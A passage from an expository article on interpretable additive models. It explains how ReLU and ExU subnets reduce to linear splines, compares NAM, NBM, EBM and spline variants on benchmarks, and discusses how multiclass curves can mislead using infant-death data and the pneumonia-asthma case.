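$$f(x) = c + \sum_k a_k\,\text{ReLU}(w_k x + b_k).$$

Each unit is zero on one side of the point where $w_k x + b_k = 0$ and a straight line on the other. The sum is therefore a chain of straight segments, in other words a spline of degree 1. Unit $k$ puts a knot at

$$t_k = -\frac{b_k}{w_k},$$

and as $x$ passes the knot from left to right, the slope of the curve changes by $a_k|w_k|$.

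The absolute value is there because a unit can face either way. If $w_k$ is positive, the unit switches on at the knot and its slope goes from 0 to $a_k w_k$. If $w_k$ is negative, the unit switches off there and its slope goes from $a_k w_k$ to 0, a change of $-a_k w_k$, which is again $a_k|w_k|$. Collecting the terms gives the whole curve:

$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta x + \sum_k a_k|w_k|\,\text{ReLU}(x - t_k), \qquad \beta = \sum_{w_k<0} a_k w_k, \quad \alpha = c + \sum_{w_k<0} a_k b_k.$$

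(A unit with $w_k = 0$ is a constant and belongs in $c$.) Nothing in this is an approximation.

Take the subnet $f(x) = 0.5 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$. Its knots are at 1 and 2, where the slope changes by 2 and by −3:

| Range | Slope | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ below 1 | 0 | $0.5$ |
| $x$ from 1 to 2 | 2 | $2x - 1.5$ |
| $x$ above 2 | −1 | $4.5 - x$ |

The curve stays at 0.5, climbs to 2.5 at $x = 2$ and then falls. Adding a left-facing unit, $0.5\,\text{ReLU}(6 - 2x)$, creates a knot at $-6/(-2) = 3$, where the slope increases by $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The unit lowers every slope to the left of 3 by 1, so the four slopes are now −1, 1, −2 and −1.

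Knots and slopes are also easier to interpret than the network's weights, because different weights can define the same function. For example, $2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $0.5\,\text{ReLU}(4x-4)$ are the same function, so a table of knots and slopes describes both in the same way, with a knot at $x=1$ where the slope increases by 2.

An ExU unit adds two knots, one at $b$ where its ramp begins and one at $b + e^{-w}$ where it ends. If its output weight is $a$, the slope changes by $ae^w$ at the first knot and by $-ae^w$ at the second. A subnet with 1,024 such units is thus a linear spline with at most 2,048 knots, which is far too many to print in a paper, though a computer can list them quickly.

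### Why depth multiplies the pieces

With more hidden layers, the number of pieces can grow much faster than the number of units. The standard example is the tent

$$T(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

which on the interval from 0 to 1 rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It takes two hidden units and has two pieces. Feed its output into a second tent. The output passes 0.5 once on the way up and once on the way down, and the second tent bends both times, so $T(T(x))$ has two peaks and four pieces. A third layer makes eight. Ten layers have only 20 hidden units between them but produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer can produce no more than 21.

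The same reasoning limits the number of pieces in Agarwal and colleagues' three-layer subnets. The 64 units of the first layer make at most 65 pieces. On each piece, the input to a second-layer unit is a straight line and can cross zero only once, so the 64 second-layer units cut each piece into at most 65. The 32 units of the last layer cut each of those into at most 33. A subnet with 6,401 parameters can therefore have at most $65 \times 65 \times 33 = 139{,}425$ pieces. Trained subnets probably have far fewer, judging by the smooth curve that this design learned from the jumpy data. Deep subnets can also be rewritten exactly as splines, but the result may be too long for a person to check.

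### Building the spline in

One can also train a spline directly, without converting a network. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) replaces each subnet with a layer that computes a cubic spline basis and a second layer that adds up the basis functions with learned weights. Gradient descent adjusts the knot positions as well as the weights, so several knots can end up near a jump. The program sorts the knots before every pass, and a penalty on small gaps keeps them from coinciding.

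In Luber and colleagues' benchmark, the NAM has more than 500,000 parameters and the spline version has fewer than 2,400. With so few parameters, it is practical to estimate how precisely the data determine each coefficient. The researchers draw many sets of coefficients from a normal distribution with the estimated spread and plot the range of the resulting curves as a confidence band.

The accuracy results are mixed. On fraud data the spline model's AUC was 0.948 and the NAM's was 0.904. On a small set of medical bills the two were about equal. On credit applications the NAM did better, 0.799 against 0.782, although Luber and colleagues state the reverse in their text. The spline model's largest gain was on California house prices, where its error was 0.396 and the NAM's was 0.483. But there they gave their model a joint surface over latitude and longitude, which no sum of one-feature curves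 can match, so the gain may have little to do with splines.

In *Understandable Relu Neural Network For Signal Classification*, Marie Guyomard and her coauthors get the same kind of model by restricting each hidden neuron of an ordinary ReLU network to one input feature. An unrestricted ReLU network divides the input space into polyhedra, with a different linear formula in each. Under the restriction, these regions are boxes, because each knot creates a boundary at one value of one feature.

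Guyomard, Barbosa and Fillatre (2023), in *Kernel Logistic Regression Approximation of an Understandable ReLU Neural Network*, show that a logistic regression on transformed features approximates such a network. Their first transformation depends on the network's random starting weights, presumably because the knots of a very wide network hardly move during training. They then replace it with a fixed, non-random one. Training the resulting regression is certain to converge, and a given dataset has exactly one solution. A NAM offers neither guarantee, and two runs on the same data can give visibly different curves.

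### Shared basis functions

A NAM's size grows with the number of features, since every feature brings another network. In 2022 Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, proposed training one larger network for all of them. It takes a single number and returns 100 values $h_1(x), \dots, h_{100}(x)$, and each feature mixes these in its own proportions:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} a_{jk}\,h_k(x_j).$$

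This resembles the B-spline basis, except that the basis functions are learned and shared by all features. The shared network in the neural basis model (NBM) has 62,820 parameters and each feature adds 101, while a NAM uses about 6,402 per feature. The two models are about the same size at ten features, and the NBM is about 39 times smaller at 1,000.

When there are several classes, an NBM still has only one curve per feature, multiplied by a separate number for each class. This is easier to read than a separate curve for every class, but a feature cannot have a peak for one class and a steady rise for another.

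Radenovic and colleagues also measured how much the curves change from run to run by training each model 100 times on the California house prices with different random starts and centering the curves. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the features, was 0.99 for the NAM and 0.20 for the NBM, though their prediction errors were almost the same, at 0.572 and 0.564. Most of the disagreement was in regions with few houses, where a NAM's subnet has little data to learn from but the NBM's shared network can also learn from the other features. A curve from a single NAM is therefore weak evidence where data are sparse. The NBM's curve varies less there but isn't necessarily more accurate, since its runs may all make the same error.

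### Accuracy in 2026

The choice among these designs affects accuracy less than one might expect. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on six classification datasets with hundreds or thousands of features. NODE-GAM builds its curves from decision trees trained by gradient descent. The last column shows a NAM that picks 50 inputs during training and ignores the rest. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

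| Dataset (features) | Logistic regression | NAM | NBM | EBM | NODE-GAM | NAM with 50 curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors (561) | 98.2 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| Spoken letters (617) | 95.8 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| Clothing images (784) | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| Epsilon (2,000) | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 84.4 |
| Guillermo (4,296) | 72.0 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
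| Digits 4 and 9 (5,000) | 97.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 94.4 |

On three of the six datasets, plain logistic regression beat every model with curves. On the other three, the curves helped by up to five points, but no single design was best on all three. The last column matters more for interpretability, because 5,000 curves are too many for anyone to read. Cutting them to 50 lowered the score by one to five points. Keeping 500 avoided most of that loss, but 500 plots are still a lot to read.

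The benefit of curves is clearer on smaller tabular datasets. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran two of the same models on six familiar datasets. The measure is root mean squared error (lower is better) for the first three and AUC for the others.

| Dataset | Straight lines | EBM | NODE-GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.597 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 100.2 |
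| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Curves cut the error by about a quarter on house prices and by 30% on bicycle rentals, but barely improved the three classifiers. Koike did not tune the models, so the small gaps between EBM and NODE-GAM are weak evidence of which is better.

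Differences between studies can be larger than differences between models. Agarwal and colleagues report an AUC of 0.980 for the NAM on credit-card fraud, Radenovic and colleagues report 0.977, and Luber and colleagues, who used fewer than half of the transactions, report 0.904. Most of the scores are close, so a modeler could reasonably choose a design by how easy its curves are to analyze, and splines and networks differ a great deal in that respect.

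### Which questions are easy to answer

A patient may want to know more about a prediction than its list of contributions. Would the verdict have been the same whatever her cholesterol? Which few facts about her settled it? Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, asked how much computation such questions take. They count a question as easy if the time to answer it grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The hard ones are at least as hard as problems for which no such method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. These are their results for features that vary continuously:

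| Question | Spline curves | Network or tree curves |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features alone guarantee the decision? | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard |
| What is the fewest features that could change it? | Easy | Hard |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | Easy | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the score? | Easy | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard |

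The first three questions can all be answered from the minimum and maximum of each curve. Suppose the logit is positive and we hold some features fixed while the others vary freely. The decision is guaranteed if the lowest possible logit is still positive. In an additive model, we can minimize each free feature's curve separately, so the lowest possible logit is the intercept plus the fixed features' contributions plus the minimum of each free curve. This doesn't work for an ordinary network, because the value of one feature that lowers the logit most may depend on the values of the others.

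Finding the minimum of a cubic spline takes little work. On each interval the curve is a cubic, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends or where the derivative, a quadratic, equals zero, which leaves at most four points to check. For a linear spline, checking the knots and the ends of the range is enough. A deep subnet may have exponentially many pieces, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding its minimum is hard in general, even though it has only one input.

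The difficulty disappears for features with only a few possible values, since a program can evaluate any kind of curve at every one of them. Many medical and financial tables have such features, and rounding a continuous feature into bins also limits it to a few values. Only the question of whether a feature is irrelevant becomes harder. A feature with a small effect still matters if some combination of the other features brings the logit close enough to zero, and when the features are discrete, a program may have to search a very large number of combinations to find out.

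The two SHAP rows cover the score and the yes-or-no decision. For the score, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus that contribution's average, and with network curves this average is hard to compute over a continuous range. SHAP software usually averages over rows of data instead, which takes one evaluation per row, so this hardness result matters little in practice. The yes-or-no decision is no longer additive because of the cutoff at zero, and its SHAP values are hard to compute even with splines.

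Coarser rounding helps here if the features have few possible values. With contributions rounded to hundredths, the heart formula has only about a thousand possible logits, from −6.61 to 3.44. A program can go through the features one at a time and count how many combinations produce each logit, without listing the combinations.

### What settles Patient B's prediction

The heart formula gave Patient B, the older man who smokes, a logit of 1.49, and so classified him as having heart disease. The method of Bassan and colleagues finds the fewest facts about him that guarantee this result:

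1. For each feature, find the lowest contribution it could make, and subtract that from its actual contribution. This is its worst-case loss.
2. Sort the features by worst-case loss.
3. Free the features one at a time, smallest loss first, for as long as the total loss stays below 1.49.
4. The features that are still fixed are the answer.

The losses depend on how far each feature may move. Assume that the yes-or-no features can be 0 or 1 and the other three can take any value in the survey's range. In standard deviations from the mean, age ranges from −2.3 to 1.63, general health from −1.41 to 2.33, and physical health (0 to 30 bad days) from −0.487 to 2.955.

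| Feature | Lowest contribution | Worst-case loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty walking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical health | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Smoking | 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| High cholesterol | 0 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Sex | 0 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| General health | −0.07 | 1.68 | 3.79 |
| Age | −2.13 | 4.31 | 8.10 |

Changing the first five features together can lower the logit by at most 0.71, which leaves it at 0.78. Changing sex as well could lower it by 2.11 and reverse the decision. So age, general health and sex are enough to determine the decision here, and the model flags every man with Patient B's age and health rating, whatever his answers to the other five questions.

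No smaller set works. Fixing only two features would mean freeing six, and even the six smallest losses add up to 2.11, which is more than 1.49. The order of the search can affect the size of the set it finds. A program that tried sex first would have freed it, since 1.40 is less than 1.49, and would then have had to keep smoking, cholesterol, age and general health fixed. That set is larger than necessary, even though none of its four features can be dropped.

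Conversely, the same table shows that changing one feature can be enough to reverse the decision. A change in age could do it, and so could a better health rating, which could lower the logit by 1.68. Changing only his sex would not, because the logit would be 0.09, still slightly on the side of disease.

A worst-case loss is the difference in height between two points on a single curve, so, unlike an uncentered contribution, it does not depend on how the model's constants are divided among its terms.

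They depend heavily on the assumed ranges. If age could move by only one survey group in either direction, its worst-case loss would be about 0.20, and sex and general health alone would guarantee the decision. Because all the free features may take their worst values at once, the guarantee also covers combinations that rarely occur, such as excellent general health with thirty bad days in a month.

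The intercept matters even more. The likely correction for class balancing lowers every logit by 2.26. Patient B's becomes −0.77, so the model now classifies him as healthy. The smallest sufficient set for this classification is that he has had no stroke and has no difficulty walking. With those two features fixed, the other six could raise the logit by at most 0.61, which is too little to change the classification. This explanation shares no feature with the first one, even though the curves and the patient are the same.

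### Finding the minimum of a network's curve

For a NAM, the lowest point of each curve is harder to find, and a plot can miss it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, point out that people usually draw these curves by evaluating the subnets at sample points. In their illustration, the sampled plots suggest that fixing one feature guarantees a positive output, but another feature's curve dips far enough between the samples to reverse the decision. ExU units can easily produce such a dip. Two opposing units with $w = 3.5$ make one about 0.06 wide, which a plot with a point every 0.1 can miss.

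The method uses verification software, which can prove that a network's output never falls below a given value on a given range. For each curve, it starts with an interval that must contain the minimum. The verifier checks whether the whole curve lies above the midpoint, and the method keeps the half that must contain the minimum and repeats. It can stop before finding any minimum exactly, once the intervals are narrow enough to rank the worst-case losses. A binary search through the ordered features then finds where the decision stops being guaranteed, which takes about ten checks for a thousand features. For an ordinary network, finding the smallest sufficient set can take exponentially many checks.

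For the subnets that Agarwal and colleagues used, a verifier may not be necessary. A one-layer ExU subnet reaches its minimum at one of at most 2,048 knots or at an end of the range. A three-layer subnet has at most 139,425 pieces, which a computer can also search quickly. The hardness result describes how the work can grow as subnets get deeper, so it doesn't rule out a complete search of subnets this small.

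## Causes of infant death: why curves mislead with more than two classes

The heart disease model has two classes, so one curve per feature is enough to read it: the difference between the two classes' curves. With three or more classes, a class's curve can rise while the probability of that class falls. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* and proposed a correction, which they tried on a model of infant deaths.

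Zhang and colleagues' data cover all live births in the United States in 2011, about 3.96 million, with 85 features each. The 12 classes are "alive", the ten most common causes of death, and all other causes. They also made a smaller dataset that keeps only 1% of the survivors. The sizes of the two datasets imply about 23,600 deaths, or 6 per 1,000 births.

The model is an EBM extended to several classes, with one curve for each combination of feature and class, 1,020 in all. On the smaller dataset, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 23.6%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Logistic regression got 21.3%, and boosted trees that can use interactions got 24.6%. The curves therefore describe a model that is often wrong about the cause of death, though the much more flexible boosted trees did only slightly better.

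### Eleven curves that look alike

Software for such models commonly picks a base class and plots each other class's logit minus that of the base. Here the natural base is "alive", whose curve is then flat at zero. The other eleven curves all fell, both as birthweight rose from 0 to 3,000 grams and as the Apgar score, a rating of the baby's condition five minutes after birth, rose from 0 to 9. So low weight and a low score seemed to raise the risk of almost every kind of death. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

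The curves look alike because the base class affects all of them. Each one shows a feature's effect on

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{\text{alive}}} = \log p_k - \log p_{\text{alive}}.$$

The smallest babies are much less likely to survive, so the second term raises all eleven curves at the low end of the birthweight scale. A cause of death can be less likely among the smallest babies even though its curve is highest there.

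### Adding one function to every class

Choosing a base class is one case of a more general freedom. Write $f_{jk}$ for the curve of feature $j$ in the logit of class $k$. Take any function $g_j$ for each feature and add it to that feature's curve in every class. Every logit $F_k$ then increases by the same amount, $G(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{F_k + G}}{\sum_l e^{F_l + G}} = \frac{e^{G}\,e^{F_k}}{e^{G}\sum_l e^{F_l}} = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_l e^{F_l}} = p_k.$$

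The factor $e^G$ cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. The functions $g_j$ can have any slopes, waves or jumps. Centering the curves doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it removes only constants. More data doesn't resolve it either, because all these versions fit any dataset equally well. The version the modeler gets depends on details such as the starting values and penalties used in training.

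Consider three classes and one feature $x$, with logits $(x, 0, -x)$. Adding $2x$ to each gives $(3x, 2x, x)$.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either version at $x = 0$: logits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either version at $x = 0$: probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First version at $x = 1$: logits | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second version at $x = 1$: logits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Either version at $x = 1$: probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

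In the second version, the logit of class 3 rises from 0 to 1 while its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues plot six versions of another small model that all make identical predictions, even though all three curves rise in one version, fall in another and oscillate in a third.

The difference between two classes' curves is the same in every version, because $g_j$ cancels in the subtraction too. But with twelve classes, each feature has 66 such differences, too many to read. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several other reasons why an additive model's curves may not be unique, but this one arises even when the features are unrelated.

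### Directions that hold for everyone

Some conclusions about direction are safe in every version. Suppose one feature changes, the others stay the same, and the logit of class $k$ changes by $\delta_k$. The ratio of the new probability to the old is

$$\frac{p_k^{\text{new}}}{p_k} = \frac{e^{\delta_k}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{\delta_l}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so the classes' ratios are in the same order as the changes in their logits. Zhang and colleagues call this ranking consistency. The denominator is a weighted average of the $e^{\delta_l}$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The class with the largest $\delta$ therefore cannot lose probability, and the class with the smallest cannot gain it, whatever the person's other features. A class in between can gain or lose probability. The heart formula has only two classes, so it avoids this problem.

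In the three-class diabetes model of Almodóvar and colleagues, age contributes a straight line to each logit, with slopes of −0.05, −0.112 and −0.092 for classes 0, 1 and 2. All three lines fall, but the three probabilities cannot all fall, because they add up to 1. Class 0's line falls most slowly and class 1's falls fastest, so by the ranking rule, the probability of class 0 must rise with age for every patient and that of class 1 must fall.

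The direction for class 2 depends on the patient. In general, the slope of a log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_j} = f'_{jk} - \sum_l p_l f'_{jl},$$

the curve's own slope minus an average of all the classes' slopes, weighted by their probabilities. For class 2 this is $0.020\,p_1 - 0.042\,p_0$. At the overall class frequencies of 54%, 35% and 11% it is negative, so the probability falls. For a patient with $p_1$ more than 2.1 times $p_0$, it rises.

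### Choosing one version

Since all the versions predict the same, one can choose the version that is easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues propose two requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** At each value of a feature, take everyone in the data with that value and average the slopes of their log-probabilities for a class. The class's curve must not slope in the opposite direction.
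- **Smoothness.** The total of the squared slopes and squared jumps, over all the curves, should be as small as possible. Readers tend to look for a cause behind every jump, so the choice of version should not create any unnecessary ones.

Their method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), works on a finished model. For each feature, it does the following at each value:

1. Compute the average slope of the log-probability for every class, and divide the classes into rising and falling ones.
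2. Find the smallest slope among the rising classes' curves and the largest among the falling classes' curves. Ranking consistency guarantees that the first is at least as large as the second, so there is a gap between them.
3. Take the mean slope of all the curves. If it lies in the gap, subtract it from every slope. If not, subtract the nearer end of the gap.
4. Add up the new slopes from left to right to get the corrected curves.

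Subtracting the mean makes the sum of squares as small as possible, while staying in the gap keeps every direction right. (The paper's printed algorithm uses the heights of the curves in its last formula, where the derivation requires their slopes.)

API turns the second version of the small example into the first by subtracting the mean slope, 2, from the slopes 3, 2 and 1, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Class 2 then has a flat curve, although its probability rises from 0.24 at $x = -1$ to 0.33 at $x = 0$ and falls back to 0.24 at $x = 1$. A flat curve satisfies the monotonicity axiom however the probability changes.

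An invented model of newborns shows how the correction changes a plot relative to "alive". The model includes two causes of death, and its slopes are per kilogram of birthweight. For simplicity, all babies of the same weight have the same probabilities.

| | Alive | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope relative to "alive" | 0 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Small babies: probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
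| Small babies: slope of log-probability | 0.16 | −1.84 | 0.06 |
| Small babies: slope after API | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Larger babies: probability | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Larger babies: slope of log-probability | 0.01 | −1.99 | −0.09 |
| Larger babies: slope after API | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0 |

Among small babies, cause B becomes more likely as weight increases, but its curve relative to "alive" falls. API corrects the curve and makes it rise. Among larger babies, the plot relative to "alive" was already almost exactly right, because survival is nearly certain, so comparing with it changes little. The mean slope for these babies, −0.7, is outside the gap, so API subtracts −0.1 instead and leaves cause B with a flat curve.

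A plot relative to a base class misleads most where that class is no longer nearly certain. The base class here is survival, at 99.4% of babies, so these are the lowest birth weights and Apgar scores, which are also the values a doctor would look at first.

The two axioms can also conflict, as they do for the larger babies. Subtracting −0.7 would give the smoothest curves, but cause B's curve would then slope upward while its probability falls. API gives priority to monotonicity, so the paper's claim that API satisfies both axioms is slightly too strong.

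The corrected slopes are reliable only for direction. For small babies, survival and cause B get similar slopes, 0.7 and 0.6, though the log-probability of survival rises more than twice as fast as that of cause B. The curves could instead use the average slopes of the log-probabilities. By the formula above, these averages differ from the original slopes by the same amount in every class, so this version is equivalent too. On average, its slopes would have the right size as well as the right direction, though the curves might be rougher.

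### What the corrected curves showed

After the correction, the causes of death no longer looked alike. As birthweight and the Apgar score decrease, Zhang and colleagues found these patterns:

| Class | Lower birthweight | Lower Apgar score |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Less likely | Less likely |
| Preterm birth, complications of pregnancy, problems with the placenta or cord, sepsis | More likely | More likely |
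| Respiratory distress, hemorrhage | More likely | Most likely at 3 to 4 |
| Circulatory problems | Somewhat more likely | Most likely at 3 to 4 |
| Congenital malformations | Most likely at 1.5 kg | More likely |
| Sudden unexpected death | Slightly more likely | Changes least |
| Accidents | Less likely for the smallest babies | Not discussed |

Medical experts confirmed the birthweight patterns. But each baby can be in only one class, and a baby who dies of prematurity in the first days can't die in an accident months later, so the lower probability of accidental death doesn't mean that tiny babies are safer from accidents. The same competition between causes may explain why respiratory distress peaks at a score of 3 to 4 and not at 0. The plot relative to "alive" partly removes this effect, because it compares accidental death only with survival. The mistake was to read that plot as showing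 each cause's probability.

The agreement with experts is encouraging, but it is an informal test. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether people draw fewer wrong conclusions from corrected curves than from the usual plot.

### An average can hide the individual

The monotonicity axiom concerns an average over everyone with the same value of a feature, so one person's probability can still move in the opposite direction to the corrected curve. For example, suppose one patient in the diabetes model has probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for classes 0, 1 and 2, and another has 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The log-probability of class 2 has a slope with age of −0.036 for the first patient and 0.008 for the second. If the data consisted of equal numbers of such patients, the average slope would be −0.014, and the corrected curve would fall with age even though the probability of class 2 rises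 for half of them.

In this example the average probability also moves in the opposite direction to the curve. Multiplying each slope by the patient's probability of class 2 gives about −0.0004 for the first patient and 0.0023 for the second, so the average probability rises with age. Zhang and colleagues introduce the axiom as a condition on the average predicted probability, but their formula averages the logarithm of that probability, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 30% to 60%.

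No choice of $g_j$ can fix this for everyone, because a single curve can't slope both up and down at the same age. For an individual patient, it is better to vary the feature in all the logits at once, apply the softmax and plot the probabilities. This takes little computation and gives the same result for every version of the model.

### What newer classifiers do

Almodóvar and colleagues read their diabetes model one class at a time, and write that their tools extend to several classes by "repeating the procedure for each class logit". Some of their conclusions still hold when all three logits are compared. They report that class 0 becomes less likely with higher codes for insulin and more likely with higher codes for glipizide, another diabetes drug. Going from code 0 to code 3 of insulin changes the three logits by −0.53, −0.09 and −0.29, so class 0 loses probability for every patient.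 The same step for glipizide changes them by 0.64, 0.01 and −0.45, so class 0 gains probability for every patient.

The ranking of features is less reliable. Almodóvar and colleagues rank features separately for each class by the variance of their contributions, and find age to be important in all three. But adding $0.092 \times \text{age}$ to every logit flattens the age curve of class 2 and reduces its variance to zero, without changing any prediction. The distances they use to find similar patients also depend on which of these equivalent sets of curves is used.

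Cheon and colleagues also give each class its own additive score. They correctly describe the breakdown of each logit as exact, but many other exact breakdowns give the same probabilities.

InterpretML is the software package that includes EBMs. Its *EBM Internals* explains how the package stores a logit for every class and bin, using an example that appears to be uncorrected. Moving from Fiji to Peru in that example changes the three logits by 1.29, −2.11 and 1.04. After API, the changes would either add up to zero or include a zero, and these do neither. The package's release notes from August 2020 to July 2025, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, do not mention the method. The closest entry is an experimental improvement to multiclass graphs in 2020. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still calls multiclass problems a challenge for interpreting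 additive models.

Salvadé and Hillel (2026) avoid the problem in ParamBoost, an additive model with cubic curves, by letting the modeler restrict a feature to one class's logit. In their example, white blood cell count affects only the logit for blood cancer, so the probability of blood cancer rises and falls with the curve for every patient. Of the 13 additive models they compare, only ParamBoost and the R package mgcv offer this option. Even a straight line in the logit gives an S-shaped probability, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to the curvature of the probability, although they say it does.

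The restriction would also prevent the model from representing the differences between causes that Zhang and colleagues found. If birthweight could enter only the logit for preterm complications, a change in weight would multiply the probabilities of the other eleven classes by the same factor.

*EviNAM* (2026) suggests that each feature could instead produce its own class probabilities, which add up to 1. Averaging these across features would give the final probabilities without a softmax, so every contribution would be on the probability scale. But with ten equally weighted features, none could change a probability by more than 0.1, so even the clearest test result could not establish a diagnosis on its own.

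## Pneumonia and asthma: what a curve says about the model and about patients

With two classes, a feature's curve always slopes in the same direction as its effect on the predicted probability, but it can still badly mislead a doctor. In the best-known example, from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), an additive model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

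### Why a hospital project rejected its best model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

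The reason was that another method, which learned readable if-then rules, had found that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

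Nobody had seen the rule that asthma lowers risk in the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that such accurate models must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might learn that they were at low risk and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could repair it by changing one weight.

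The intensive-care explanation is plausible and widely accepted, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures on how patients with asthma were treated. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a later paper by Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, describes the explanation as something researchers suspect.

### Curves made of steps

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the 1990s datasets with the kind of model now called an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Its curves consist of flat steps. Training goes as follows, with the default settings that Zhang and colleagues list:

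1. Set every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature and fit a small decision tree that uses only this feature. A tree with three leaves cuts the feature's range at two points and gives one correction for each of the three pieces.
3. Fit 100 such trees to random resamples of the patients, average them, multiply the result by 0.01 and add it to the feature's curve.
4. Go on to the next feature, and keep going round all of them, up to 5,000 times, until the error on held-out patients stops falling.

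Suppose the model currently gives everyone a probability of 0.11, and 5% of the patients who fall in one piece of the curve died. The correction for this piece is $(0.05 - 0.11)/(0.11 \times 0.89) = -0.61$ on the logit scale, so one visit lowers the curve there by only 0.006. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) explains that taking such small steps in rotation makes the order of the features matter less. With large steps, the first feature could absorb an effect it shares with later ones.

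A sum of step functions is another step function, so software can store each curve as a table with one number per bin. Unlike a smooth spline, the curve can jump anywhere. Caruana and colleagues also fitted splines to the pneumonia data and found the same broad trends with less detail. They report that the splines' accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression, and conclude that the extra detail in the steps is probably real.

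Step functions do not always outperform splines, however. Splines had higher balanced accuracy than Zhang and colleagues' multiclass EBM on one of five datasets (0.998 against 0.972), although Zhang and colleagues write that their EBM beat spline models on all five.

### What the pneumonia model found

The dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and 46 features, including age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-rays. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

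| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The test set probably contains about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01. The differences between AUCs have smaller standard errors because every model was tested on the same patients, but the models' ranking is still uncertain. The safe conclusion is that the additive models lost no accuracy.

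Logistic regression was at a disadvantage here because medical experts had cut its continuous features into ranges, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72. When Caruana and colleagues gave their best model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression seems to come from the finer curves. The table leaves out the old neural networks, but the additive model performed as well as the best of them, according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

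The model again learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern was visible in a plot. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which looked suspicious. Perhaps these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The plots revealed both even though nobody had been looking for them, which is good evidence that plotting curves is useful.

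The heart-rate plot revealed that about 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the data don't determine the curve's height as it crosses that range.

### Three conclusions from one curve

A reader might draw three conclusions from the asthma curve. One is that the model lowers the logit of a patient with asthma. This is exactly true, because the curve is part of the formula. (If a feature also appears in a pairwise term, its curve is only part of its effect.)

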